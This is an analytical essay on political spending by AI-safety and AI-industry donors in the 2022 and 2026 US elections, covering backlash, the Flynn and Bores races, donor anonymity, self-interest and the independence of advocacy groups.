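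Only an experiment could measure the cost of a vote well. A campaign could choose at random which neighbourhoods receive its leaflets and compare the votes afterwards. At $300 a vote, even $300,000 moves only about one voter in 90. That effect would be hard to detect in one race, so several campaigns would have to run the same experiment and combine their results. Campaigns in a close race may also refuse to withhold leaflets from half their voters for research.

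Nobody can observe a 1-in-5,000 cut in existential risk, but donors can check some of the steps that lead to it. If AI safety donors help another candidate win, they can check whether the federal budget a few years later includes anything like the $50 million a year for safety research that Neyman expected Bores to bring in.

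## Does political giving provoke a backlash that cancels its effect?

Neyman took 10% off the value of a gift to Alex Bores because it might lead a hostile super PAC to spend more. That discount covers only counterspending, but a gift can backfire in other ways. Rivals can turn voters against a candidate by telling them who is paying for the campaign. And if most AI safety money helps one party, politicians in the other may start to treat AI safety as their opponents' cause.

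The 2022 and 2026 elections show signs of all these effects, but a backlash did not clearly cancel the effect of AI safety donors' giving in any race.

### How strong would a backlash have to be?

Suppose that each extra dollar for a candidate leads opponents to spend r more dollars, and that each of their dollars moves e times as many votes. The gift then keeps this share of its value:

share left = 1 − r × e

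If opponents add 50 cents for every dollar given and their advertisements work equally well, the gift keeps half its value. Neyman's 10% corresponds to r × e = 0.1. To cancel the gift, opponents would have to match every extra dollar, or spend less on much more effective advertisements. Even then, the donor might gain something if the opponents would otherwise have spent that money against another candidate the donor likes.

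A single large purchase is enough for rivals to say that AI companies are trying to buy the seat, so stigma doesn't grow steadily with each dollar. Suppose this accusation loses a candidate 3,000 votes, and that winning each vote costs $700, as in Neyman's April estimate for Bores. A super PAC would have to spend $2.1 million to make up for the lost votes. If it spent only $500,000, the candidate would be worse off. Once the accusation is public, another gift probably adds little to it. Stigma should therefore be a bigger concern for a super PAC deciding whether to enter a race than for an individual giving $3,500 to a candidate whose backers are already an issue.

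Polarisation would cancel the benefit of a gift if it reduced the chance of a good AI law by as much as the gift's help to the candidate raised it. If electing an AI safety champion raises the chance of such a law by two percentage points, then on Neyman's figures a $7,000 gift on launch day raised the chance of the law by about 1 in 60,000, because it raised Bores's chance of winning by 0.08 points. Safety groups and populist critics of AI companies spent $44.4 million through super PACs in 2026, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). If polarisation grows in proportion to the money spent, that $44.4 million would have to make the law about 10 percentage points less likely before the $7,000 did more harm than good. A drop that large is possible, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and therefore some support from both parties, but nobody has shown that the spending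 caused a drop close to that size.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

Flynn had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness but had never held office. In 2022 he ran in the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th district, a new seat with no incumbent. Outside groups spent $12.3 million to support him and $1.7 million to support his main opponent, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Most of the money for Flynn came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known donor in effective altruism.

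House Majority PAC, a super PAC allied with House Democratic leaders, spent about $1 million on Flynn, and his rivals jointly condemned the PAC for interfering in a primary. Filings later showed that Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million. Salinas won with about twice Flynn's share of the vote.

Counterspending can't explain this result. Even if all the outside money for Salinas was spent in response to Bankman-Fried, it came to only 14 cents for each dollar spent on Flynn. To cancel the effect of the spending on Flynn, each dollar for Salinas would have had to be about seven times as effective as a dollar for Flynn.

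Stigma is a more plausible explanation. Voters saw a flood of advertisements for Flynn, a newcomer, and could easily conclude that a cryptocurrency billionaire was forcing him on them. But Flynn also had few local supporters, as his tiny share of donations from Oregon shows, and might have lost to an experienced legislator anyway. Even if the stigma lost him thousands of votes, the advertising may have won him more, since an unknown first-time candidate in a crowded field would normally expect much less than the 19% he received.

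Some effective altruists concluded that a candidate needs a modest amount of early money and gains little from a huge amount later. In Adam Bonica's data on earlier primaries, candidates with about 90% of the money, as Flynn had, won roughly 85% of the time. But very few of them owed their advantage to one out-of-state donor, so the pattern was a poor guide to Flynn's chances. Others thought donors should look for people with long ties to a district, or should win over community leaders before buying ads. Some still considered the attempt worth making, because the movement had no other way to learn how to run a campaign.

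These lessons are sensible, but they come from a single defeat. A candidate funded mostly by one person also depends on that person's reputation for years after the election. This risk became clear only later, when FTX collapsed in November 2022 and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the next year. Any politician who had accepted his help then had to explain it.

### Who spent what in New York's 12th district?

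Published figures for the Bores race look inconsistent because they count different groups.

| Spending | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1M | Stan |
| Public First network, for Bores | $13.2M | Sledge's total for both networks, minus $8.1M |
| Public First network, for Bores | About $15M | Stan |
| Chris Larsen, for Bores | About $3.5M, pledged | Brown and colleagues |
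| All super PACs, for Bores | About $19M | Leicht |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal filings to put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Stan gives a slightly higher figure for Public First, perhaps because of later filings or an allied group. Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged to spend $3.5 million, which brings the total for Bores to between $17 million and $18.5 million, close to Leicht's $19 million.

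Another set of figures supports the higher total. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent a combined $105.6 million on this primary and the Senate elections in Ohio and Nebraska. About $64 million went to Ohio and about $14 million to Nebraska, which leaves roughly $27 million for New York. If $8.1 million of that opposed Bores, about $19 million supported him.

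Leading the Future moved first, launching in August 2025 with $100 million. It said it would oppose politicians who, in its view, held back the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). Bores entered the race in October, and by his account the network's donors pledged $10 million to stop him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Brad Carson and his colleagues then created the Public First super PACs to counter Leading the Future. It quotes Larsen as saying that his pledge "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates, though Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors, not from the company. Anthropic explained its own gift to Public First Action in similar terms, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily (WYSU, 2026).

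The safety side did the clearest counterspending in this race, responding to Leading the Future's $8.1 million with more than twice as much. By the formula above, Leading the Future's donors had more reason to worry about backlash than Bores's donors did, but the group still got the result it wanted.

There is little sign that the money for Bores drew more money against him. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, less than the $10 million that Bores says its donors had pledged, although it had plenty of money left. Even if all of that spending was a response to his supporters, each dollar against him would have had to be more than twice as effective as a dollar for him to cancel theirs. Attack advertisements probably don't have that much of an advantage. In 2007 Richard Lau and two colleagues reviewed 111 studies of negative campaigning and found that it was no better at winning votes than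 positive campaigning. But his supporters' money kept Bores competitive, and his opponents might not have spent $8.1 million against a hopeless candidate.

### How each side used the other's money

Bores told voters that wealthy AI investors were attacking him because he had passed a strong AI safety law. Leading the Future said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds were trying to buy him the seat. His rivals repeated this charge in debates, which spread it at no cost to Leading the Future. One rival, Jack Schlossberg, told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic."

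Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift on elections, but this did not protect Bores from the charge. Voters don't keep track of restrictions on grants to a 501(c)(4) group, and Anthropic's chief executive had given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC in the network. Donors' use of such a restriction will probably not prevent a candidate from being linked to an AI company.

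Nathan Calvin claims that the attacks lifted Bores from single digits, which would mean that Leading the Future's money did its donors more harm than good. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because Bores began as a little-known legislator and then raised $1.2 million at his launch. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. As a defeated candidate, he has a reason to look for something good in the experience, but he may be right that the fight taught voters about his law.

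Carson's network spent at least $13 million on the race, yet he told Brown and colleagues that Micah Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." If he saw either result as a win, the seat alone could hardly justify the cost. The spending makes more sense if Carson also wanted to show other politicians that someone would defend them.

### What happened in November?

Both AI networks backed losing Republicans in the general election. The table gives the clearest cases from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), with Stan's higher figure for South Carolina.

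| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1M–$4.8M for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
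| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, also supported Republican Senate candidates who lost in Maine, Michigan and Iowa.

Democrats won control of Congress that day (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and the losers in these races were all Republicans. Public First helped both Rutinel, a Democrat who won, and Marques, a Republican who lost. A national swing toward Democrats explains both results without any backlash against AI donors.

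High win rates are just as misleading, because super PACs choose where to spend. Fairshake, the crypto network, said its candidates won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent in 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt, and the major networks backed no underdogs.

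The same caution applies to groups closer to AI safety. According to Gage, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. But these groups also chose their targets, and voters were turning against the party in power that year.

A fairer test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with Republicans in similar seats who weren't. If only the first group did worse than their districts' usual vote predicted, stigma would be a reasonable explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because super PACs spend more on candidates who are already at risk of losing.

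### Do voters punish candidates for AI money?

Campaigns thought that hostility to technology companies would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races in which paid advertising criticised the industry, compared with two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, so it has an interest in calling this message a success. Still, campaigns usually test a message before they pay to broadcast it.

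One of those advertisements attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Her race is the best 2026 example of support that may have hurt a candidate as much as it helped. Leading the Future's $509,000 helped her in the primary but then gave opponents something to use against her. Guardrails Alliance spent $1.20 against her for every dollar Leading the Future had spent. But Guardrails Alliance might have opposed her anyway, and she might not have won the nomination without the money.

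Common Dreams reported that Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched a website, AI Money Watch, that shows which candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, criticised AI super PACs throughout his state senate campaign and won. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the AI industry was not "politically toxic".

Leading the Future often avoided mentioning AI in its advertisements. In Texas, it paid for one that called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Such advertisements can limit stigma, because voters see nothing about AI unless an opponent tells them who paid.

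Most of this hostility concerns data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more voters named corruption or the cost of living. In *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say it is unclear how much AI affected the results for Congress.

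The evidence on backlash against safety money is therefore indirect. AI Money Watch tracks only Leading the Future, and the attacks on Buckhout were also about that network. The New York debates show that rivals will use safety money against a candidate too, but no published poll shows how many votes Bores lost because of it. A voter who distrusts all AI companies may not care that Anthropic supports some regulation.

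### Did AI groups retreat?

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and its final total was about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. In July 2026, Axios had expected the biggest spending still to come, because the network had so much cash left.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, a figure that excludes spending from the last days of the campaign. White found that crypto and AI groups put 72% of their money into competitive races. The two findings are compatible because White's figure includes close primaries and the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio.

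Sledge's explanation is that the groups had learned how much the public disliked AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Other explanations fit the same figures. Advertisements change fewer minds in general elections than in primaries, so even a group that did not fear backlash would spend early. Leading the Future may be saving for 2028, or copying Fairshake's habit of rewarding allies in safe seats. The Public First super PACs were nearly out of money, which is enough to explain why they did little. Even so, an industry network that leaves $20 million unspent while its allies lose close Senate races does not automatically respond to every dollar from the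 other side, which counts against a high value of r.

### Is AI safety becoming a Democratic cause?

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, according to White. But $27 million of the Democratic total went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Without that race, the split is about $23 million for Democrats and $29 million for Republicans. Money spent on a Democratic primary doesn't take seats from Republicans, so it should anger them less than the same amount spent against a Republican in November.

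The Public First network supported Republicans in Alabama and Nebraska. But in Colorado it spent money to defeat a sitting Republican, and the two candidates who received the most from Anthropic employees were Democrats. Individual donors have few Republicans to choose from, because most candidates who make AI safety a central issue are Democrats. A Republican legislator who looks at the donor lists could reasonably conclude that AI safety donors prefer Democrats.

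Donors are not the main cause of any partisan divide, though. Most of the 136 campaigns that Tech Oversight counted were Democratic ones attacking Republicans for their ties to the industry, and they would presumably have done this even if no safety donor had given anything. One more $7,000 gift therefore probably adds very little to a divide that the parties are already creating. A network that spends $10 million on one party's candidates could add more, because its spending makes national news.

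Donors can limit the damage by supporting Republicans who have taken political risks for AI safety. Fiefia kept promoting his AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. If donors don't help politicians like him, other Republicans will conclude that AI safety donors reward only Democrats.

### Should donors spread their money?

Leicht thinks concentrated spending creates its own opposition. If everyone knows that one network speaks for AI safety, opponents know whom to attack and can raise money by attacking it. When that network endorses a candidate, Leading the Future has reason to intervene, both to keep a safety advocate out of Congress and to claim a public victory. Both networks therefore end up spending in the same districts, which drives up the price of advertising. Leicht argues that if a concentrated effort attracts enough hostile attention, opponents can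 stop it with "a fraction of the funds."

Leicht proposes funding many independent groups with different politics. One might speak to conservatives who care about national security, another to moderates who like technology, and a third to left-wing populists who want nothing to do with AI companies. Opponents would struggle to attack them all as one movement. The groups would also disagree about policy. Leicht considers this an advantage because nobody yet knows which AI laws would work best, and a single network could succeed in passing the wrong one.

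This would help most with polarisation, since a Republican candidate may accept support from a conservative group but not from one with Democratic roots. It would probably help less with stigma, because a journalist could soon show from public filings that the same Anthropic employees were paying for a dozen super PACs. Leicht replies that real disagreements between the groups would make them look less like a secret influence campaign. For that to work, donors would have to let a group oppose policies the donors like.

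Spreading also has costs. Each new group needs its own experienced staff, who are already scarce, and two groups may cancel each other's lobbying.

Leicht also presents the case for a single network. Its defenders expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and think that no Democrat can build a majority against labour unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They conclude that safety donors should ally with those groups and put everything behind one strategy. A large network can also hire pollsters, choose the few races that matter and move millions of dollars in a week. Ten groups with $1 million each could not easily have answered an $8 million attack on Bores.

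Leicht answers that extra money has less and less effect in a hard-fought race, however well a network organises the giving. Neither Bores's defeat nor Rutinel's win can settle whether that is true.

### Would unanswered industry money frighten legislators?

The strongest reason to answer Leading the Future is the effect its attacks may have on politicians outside the New York race. Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. A state senator considering an AI bill may expect it to bring $8 million of hostile advertisements in the next election. The senator has less to fear if safety donors have a record of defending legislators who face such attacks.

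This benefit could be much larger than the value of a single seat. Neyman counted only what Bores would do after winning. If defending him kept one equally useful legislator from abandoning AI safety, that alone would be worth as much as a certain victory for Bores.

This kind of fear depends on what legislators believe the money did, even if they are wrong. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for defeating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who had criticised the crypto industry, and White attributes much of its leverage in Congress to fear. In 2026 crypto super PACs spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, but he won, and White thinks their influence is now much weaker. Brown, however, was a famous former senator with a national party behind him. A state legislator with an AI bill has much less protection, so a promise of help would matter more.

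Operatives similarly defended the spending on Bores to Leicht, saying it was better than letting Leading the Future gain Fairshake's reputation for ending careers. Leicht accepts that this may have been true in 2026, but thinks the fight itself made politicians more reluctant to engage with AI. Leicht says congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, and some candidates refused to discuss it, because any race with AI money turned into a race about AI.

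More than 130 campaigns chose to criticise the technology industry in the autumn, which counts against the broadest version of Leicht's claim. But most of the critical advertisements were about data centres, prices and corruption. A politician can attack data centres without learning anything about how to prevent a catastrophe, which is the subject that matters most to safety donors, and Leicht could still be right about that. Researchers could test this by counting how many legislators sponsored frontier AI bills before and after the New York primary, and by asking those who stopped why.

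Bores's defeat may not have frightened many legislators. The winner had co-sponsored Bores's AI safety law, so voters did not reject it, and Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result.

Spreading money and concentrating it suit different jobs. Many small groups are better suited to persuading politicians who distrust each other's allies. Defending a legislator under attack requires a large sum at short notice, which favours one well-funded reserve. A reserve that spends only after industry groups have attacked someone is also less likely to start a fight, but it must already hold the money if it is to deter an attack. At the end of September, the three Public First super PACs together held less than a quarter of what Leading the Future had spent against Bores.

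## Is it legitimate for a small group of wealthy donors to fund AI politics?

A donation can be objectionable even if it helps elect a good legislator and provokes no backlash, because one rich person should not have so much say over the result. The law allows such spending, but that does not make it fair to everyone else. When the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it called restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

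Critics have four main objections to political money for AI safety. It gives a few people too much power, and much of it is anonymous. The donors may also profit from the laws their money supports, and the groups that should watch AI companies may come to depend on those companies for funding.

### Political equality

The philosopher John Rawls held that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing politics, regardless of wealth. American politics falls far short of this, and AI safety donors benefit. Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to Public First PAC equals about twelve years of income for a typical American household. Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic and its rivals as one industry whose money drowns out everyone else. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michael Beckel of Issue One says such spending helps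 decide "who is at the table" when Congress writes new laws.

Good intentions don't answer this objection. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that generous donors can still wrong people by making decisions those people should have shared in. Foreigners and future generations also face risks from AI but have no vote in American elections, so a safety donor might claim to speak for them. But nobody appointed the donor to do so, and a donor who wants faster AI progress can make the same claim about future patients who need new medicines.

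A better reply is that most of the public already wants stricter rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters got similar results. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and about eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI.

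Donors do less harm to democracy when they help the majority get what it wants than when they help a minority block it. But these polls cover regulation in general, so they don't show whether voters would accept the Great American AI Act, which safety advocates disagreed about, or would want the ban on frontier development that some donors favour. In Navigator's poll, people most trusted independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI, and an advocacy group that gets much of its money from an AI company doesn't fit that description well.

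The donors' ads also make it hard to claim a mandate from voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that ads from both AI networks often didn't mention AI. In Texas, Public First's Republican super PAC ran an ad for Carlos De La Cruz, and its Democratic super PAC ran one for Colin Allred. The network's ads sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which voters they targeted. This is ordinary politics, since campaigns choose the message that works best. Still, someone who votes for a candidate because of an ad about Trump has not expressed a view on AI safety.

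The equality objection is weakest for hard money, because the contribution cap stops one donor from having as much influence as a hundred. Donors still have more influence than everyone else, since most people can't spare $7,000.

### Does the other side's spending justify it?

Safety donors often point out that the industry spends far more. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Michigan Public, while Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million over about two years.

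In 1956 the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifying an act, which means arguing that it was right in the circumstances, from excusing it, which means accepting that it was bad but denying full responsibility. "The other side does it" is usually an excuse. If it is wrong for a few rich people to dominate a debate, adding a second group of rich people doesn't restore equality for everyone else.

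Donors can justify their spending by showing that it undoes a particular harm. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he stepped in because politicians were afraid to speak while "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might attack them. If industry threats stop candidates from supporting a law that most voters want, defending one of those candidates gives voters back a choice and makes the contest fairer, at least on that issue.

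This argument applies only to spending that responds to a threat and stays roughly in proportion to it. In New York, the safety side spent about $19 million in response to $8.1 million from its opponents. Curi reports that when Leading the Future spent less than expected in the autumn, safety advocates saw "an opportunity to fill the void", although people spending only in self-defence would have had less reason to spend.

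Leicht gives a different reply, admitting that this funding may look undemocratic but arguing that large amounts of AI money will enter politics even if every safety donor abstains. Leicht concludes that donors should at least spread their money among many groups. This is good advice about how to give, but it does not justify giving, because a donor who could have stayed out of politics is still responsible for joining in.

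### Anonymous donors

In April 2026, Transformer criticised Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. At the time, it was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) group known to be sending money to super PACs.

The group's three super PACs had raised more than $24 million by the end of September. None of it should have come from Anthropic, the group's only publicly known donor, because the company barred the use of its gifts in elections. Named donors gave only about $5.4 million of the money the super PACs raised.

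Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the day after Colorado's primary that Public First Action had routed a further $2 million through Latino Victory Fund, which works to elect Latino politicians. The fund had spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel and $1 million on ads against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Its online ads focused on issues such as immigration and drug prices. Under the reporting schedule, the fund did not have to name Public First Action until weeks after the vote.

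This was legal, and Public First Action says Latino Victory Fund chose the ads itself. The fund had endorsed Rutinel months earlier and may be better at reaching voters in a district that is 40% Latino. But a voter who wanted to know why so much money was going to support Rutinel could not have found out in time. Earlier in the year, Public First had supported Scott Wiener through another outside PAC, and the public learned of it well before election day, so the network can work with partners openly.

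One defence is that donors need protection from retaliation. Republican officials screen some job applicants by their donations, and Curi reports that Trump's allies have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. AI companies can pressure critics too. *The Influence Machine* describes how OpenAI subpoenaed leaders of advocacy groups that opposed its conversion to a for-profit company. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Elon Musk, who was suing it, but some of the subpoenas asked who funded the groups.

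American courts give weight to this fear when there is evidence for it. In *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982), the Supreme Court excused a small party from naming its donors because the party had shown a reasonable probability that they would face threats, harassment or reprisals. Its evidence included hostile phone calls, police and FBI harassment, and members who had lost their jobs.

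Public First Action has not made a comparable case. It told Transformer only that its policy is not to comment on donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who openly gave one of its super PACs $500,000, said that using a 501(c)(4) group this way "seems pretty standard". Several Anthropic employees have also given openly. Fear of retaliation is a good reason to keep a donor anonymous if they are a policy researcher who might want a federal job. It is a much weaker reason for someone who gives $5 million, because they have more influence over the election and usually less to fear from federal hiring officials.

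Transformer concedes that secrecy about donors is less dangerous than secrecy about a powerful AI model. That point answers the charge of hypocrisy better than it answers the complaint about donor secrecy, because voters need to know who is trying to influence them, whatever the cause.

Leading the Future was more open in one respect, because its super PAC named its donors. But Bot Mutiny reports that the network routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) asked political groups to "be honest about whom they represent" and stressed that Greg Brockman had given to the network in a personal capacity. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* notes that the statement didn't mention that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane,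 had advised on setting up the network. So even a complete list of donors can mislead voters about who is behind a campaign.

### Do the donors profit?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle wrote about "bootleggers and Baptists", who both wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the ban sent them customers. In AI politics one company, or even one person, can have both moral and financial motives. Anthropic says it wants regulation because AI is dangerous, but a law that burdened its rivals more than itself would make its shareholders richer.

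The size of Anthropic's gifts is weak evidence of its motives. Campaign Legal Center put the company's value at close to $1 trillion in September 2026. At that value, the $40 million Anthropic gave to Public First Action would pay for itself by raising the share price 0.004%.

The laws Anthropic asks for are better evidence. Anthropic wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that break the rules, and delay or block models that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so these powers would apply to its own products first. New York's RAISE Act covers only the largest developers, so it does little to protect Anthropic from competition by start-ups.

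Other items on its list burden Anthropic less. It wants tighter export controls on AI chips and action against "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Both would mainly hurt Chinese competitors. They may be good policies for national security, but Anthropic's support for them isn't evidence that it is acting selflessly. Even rules that apply equally to every large company may favour one that already has the staff and procedures to comply.

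Anthropic doesn't allow its gifts to be used for elections, which partly answers the fear that a company is buying candidates. But the money is still used to promote laws that the company favours.

The donations from OpenAI employees are harder to explain by self-interest. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to fight the network that OpenAI's president was funding (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave at least $428,000 to super PACs and candidates. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

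OpenAI and Anthropic employees who donated to Bores also gave similar amounts on average. Mission Local counted 45 Anthropic employees who gave him a total of $254,000, or about $5,600 each, and 16 OpenAI employees who gave $86,000, or about $5,400 each. OpenAI's president was spending millions to defeat Bores, so OpenAI staff would have had little reason to give him nearly as much per person if donors were mainly promoting their employer's interests.

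This is good evidence that these donors were sincere, but it has limits. A few dozen people gave, while OpenAI employs thousands. OpenAI says that it supports regulation and that Leading the Future does not speak for it, so the donors were opposing their president more clearly than their company. Safety researchers also have a professional interest in laws that would make companies hire more of them. The political scientist Zhao Li told Mission Local that such workers are hard to replace and presumably have secure jobs, so they risk less than most people would by defying a boss.

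Employees' jobs may give them more power than their donations do. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to Curi. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal messages. The cancelled gift was more than 100 times what the seven employees had given to Guardrails Alliance.

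Sincerity does not fully answer the self-interest objection, because people who own AI shares may honestly come to believe that the best laws are ones their company can tolerate. It is therefore more useful to ask whom a proposed law would burden than to guess whether its supporters are sincere.

### Can a group criticise the people who pay for it?

A group that depends on one company's wealth may avoid offending that company even if no one asks it to. Suppose one group proposes safety tests that Anthropic already runs, and another wants to stop Anthropic from training its next model. If Anthropic staff are the main donors, the first group will probably grow faster. After a few years, more of the people who talk to Congress will hold views that Anthropic can accept, even if each of them is honest.

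Medicine has good evidence of a similar problem. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The usual measures of study quality did not fully explain the difference, so a careful reader of any one paper might see nothing wrong with it.

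Public First Action is clearly exposed to this risk. Anthropic has supplied about $40 million of the $100 million the group says it has raised. The group may never have softened a position to please the company, but an outsider would struggle to tell, because the two mostly want the same laws. Its independence would be tested if Anthropic opposed a strict bill and the group had to choose a side.

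Donors can reply that Anthropic's staff sometimes disagree with their managers, as OpenAI's did, and that some may fund the company's harshest critics. If groups that want binding limits on Anthropic grow over time as fast as groups that want only voluntary testing, the worry is exaggerated. But observers expect critics such as PauseAI to receive little of the staff's new wealth.

A company can also influence its critics by refusing to fund them. But a group that has never received the company's money doesn't depend on it, so a watchdog does best to build up other donors before it accepts a large gift from AI company staff.

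### Is deductible giving more democratic?

Think tanks and fellowships also shape AI policy, and the public helps pay for them through the charitable tax deduction. The deduction can lower a top earner's taxes by up to 35% of a cash gift to a policy institute, but gifts to lobbying groups aren't deductible.

One of the political theorist Rob Reich's central complaints in *Just Giving* (2018) is that donors who deduct their gifts direct public money to projects that no voter or legislator has approved. The subsidy is also larger for richer people, who deduct at higher rates and have more to give. As one alternative, Reich discusses a capped tax credit that would subsidize every donor at the same rate.

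By this standard, political donations are easier to defend than charitable ones, because political donors use only their own money. A safety donor who moves $1 million from a think tank to a lobbying group gives up the tax deduction, so other taxpayers no longer help pay to promote the donor's views.

But Reich also defends foundations, though his argument suits research better than politics. He says foundations can spend years testing unusual ideas that companies see no profit in and that politicians pass over because they want results before the next election. The public can then decide whether to adopt what works. A think tank that drafts a law on AI audits fits this description, since Congress can ignore the draft. A super PAC tries to change who sits in Congress, so it influences the decision that Reich wants to leave to the public.

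Fellowships fall between the two. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to fund fellows working on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. These fellows work for elected politicians, who can reject their advice or send them away. Yet they may have more influence over a bill than an outside lobbyist, and donors to such programmes can deduct their gifts. People who object to safety donors' lobbying but accept their fellowships therefore need a reason other than how much influence the money buys.

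### What could donors and groups do about it?

The simplest remedy is for 501(c)(4) groups to name their donors voluntarily. The DISCLOSE Act, a bill that has repeatedly failed in Congress, would make groups that spend on elections name donors who give $10,000 or more. Public First Action could adopt the same threshold, which would let a policy researcher who gave $7,000 remain anonymous. The group would lose any large donor who insisted on anonymity, and those who stayed would face journalists, fundraisers and possibly hostile officials.

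A less demanding version would let the group use anonymous gifts only for education and lobbying, and pay for election work only with gifts from people who agreed to be named. It has to spend much of its money on non-election work anyway. This would be difficult because named donors had supplied so little of its super PACs' money by September. Individuals who want to be open can already give directly to a super PAC, as Cohen did. Independent trackers such as Citation Needed can then show those gifts to voters, but they cannot reveal names that a 501(c)(4) group withholds.

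Groups could also announce gifts to outside PACs before people vote. In Colorado, this would have cost Public First Action little money, but it might have lost Rutinel some votes and annoyed House Majority PAC, which, according to Transformer, had discouraged AI groups from spending in that race. If a group fears that voters would object to its support, it has a reason to tell them about it.

A group can protect its independence by limiting how much it takes from one source. Suppose Public First Action allowed no donor to supply more than a fifth of its money. With $60 million from others, it could accept only $15 million from Anthropic and would have to return $25 million. That is a lot to give up for a group facing a richer opponent. A smaller watchdog could set the limit before it received a large offer, when it would have no money to turn down.

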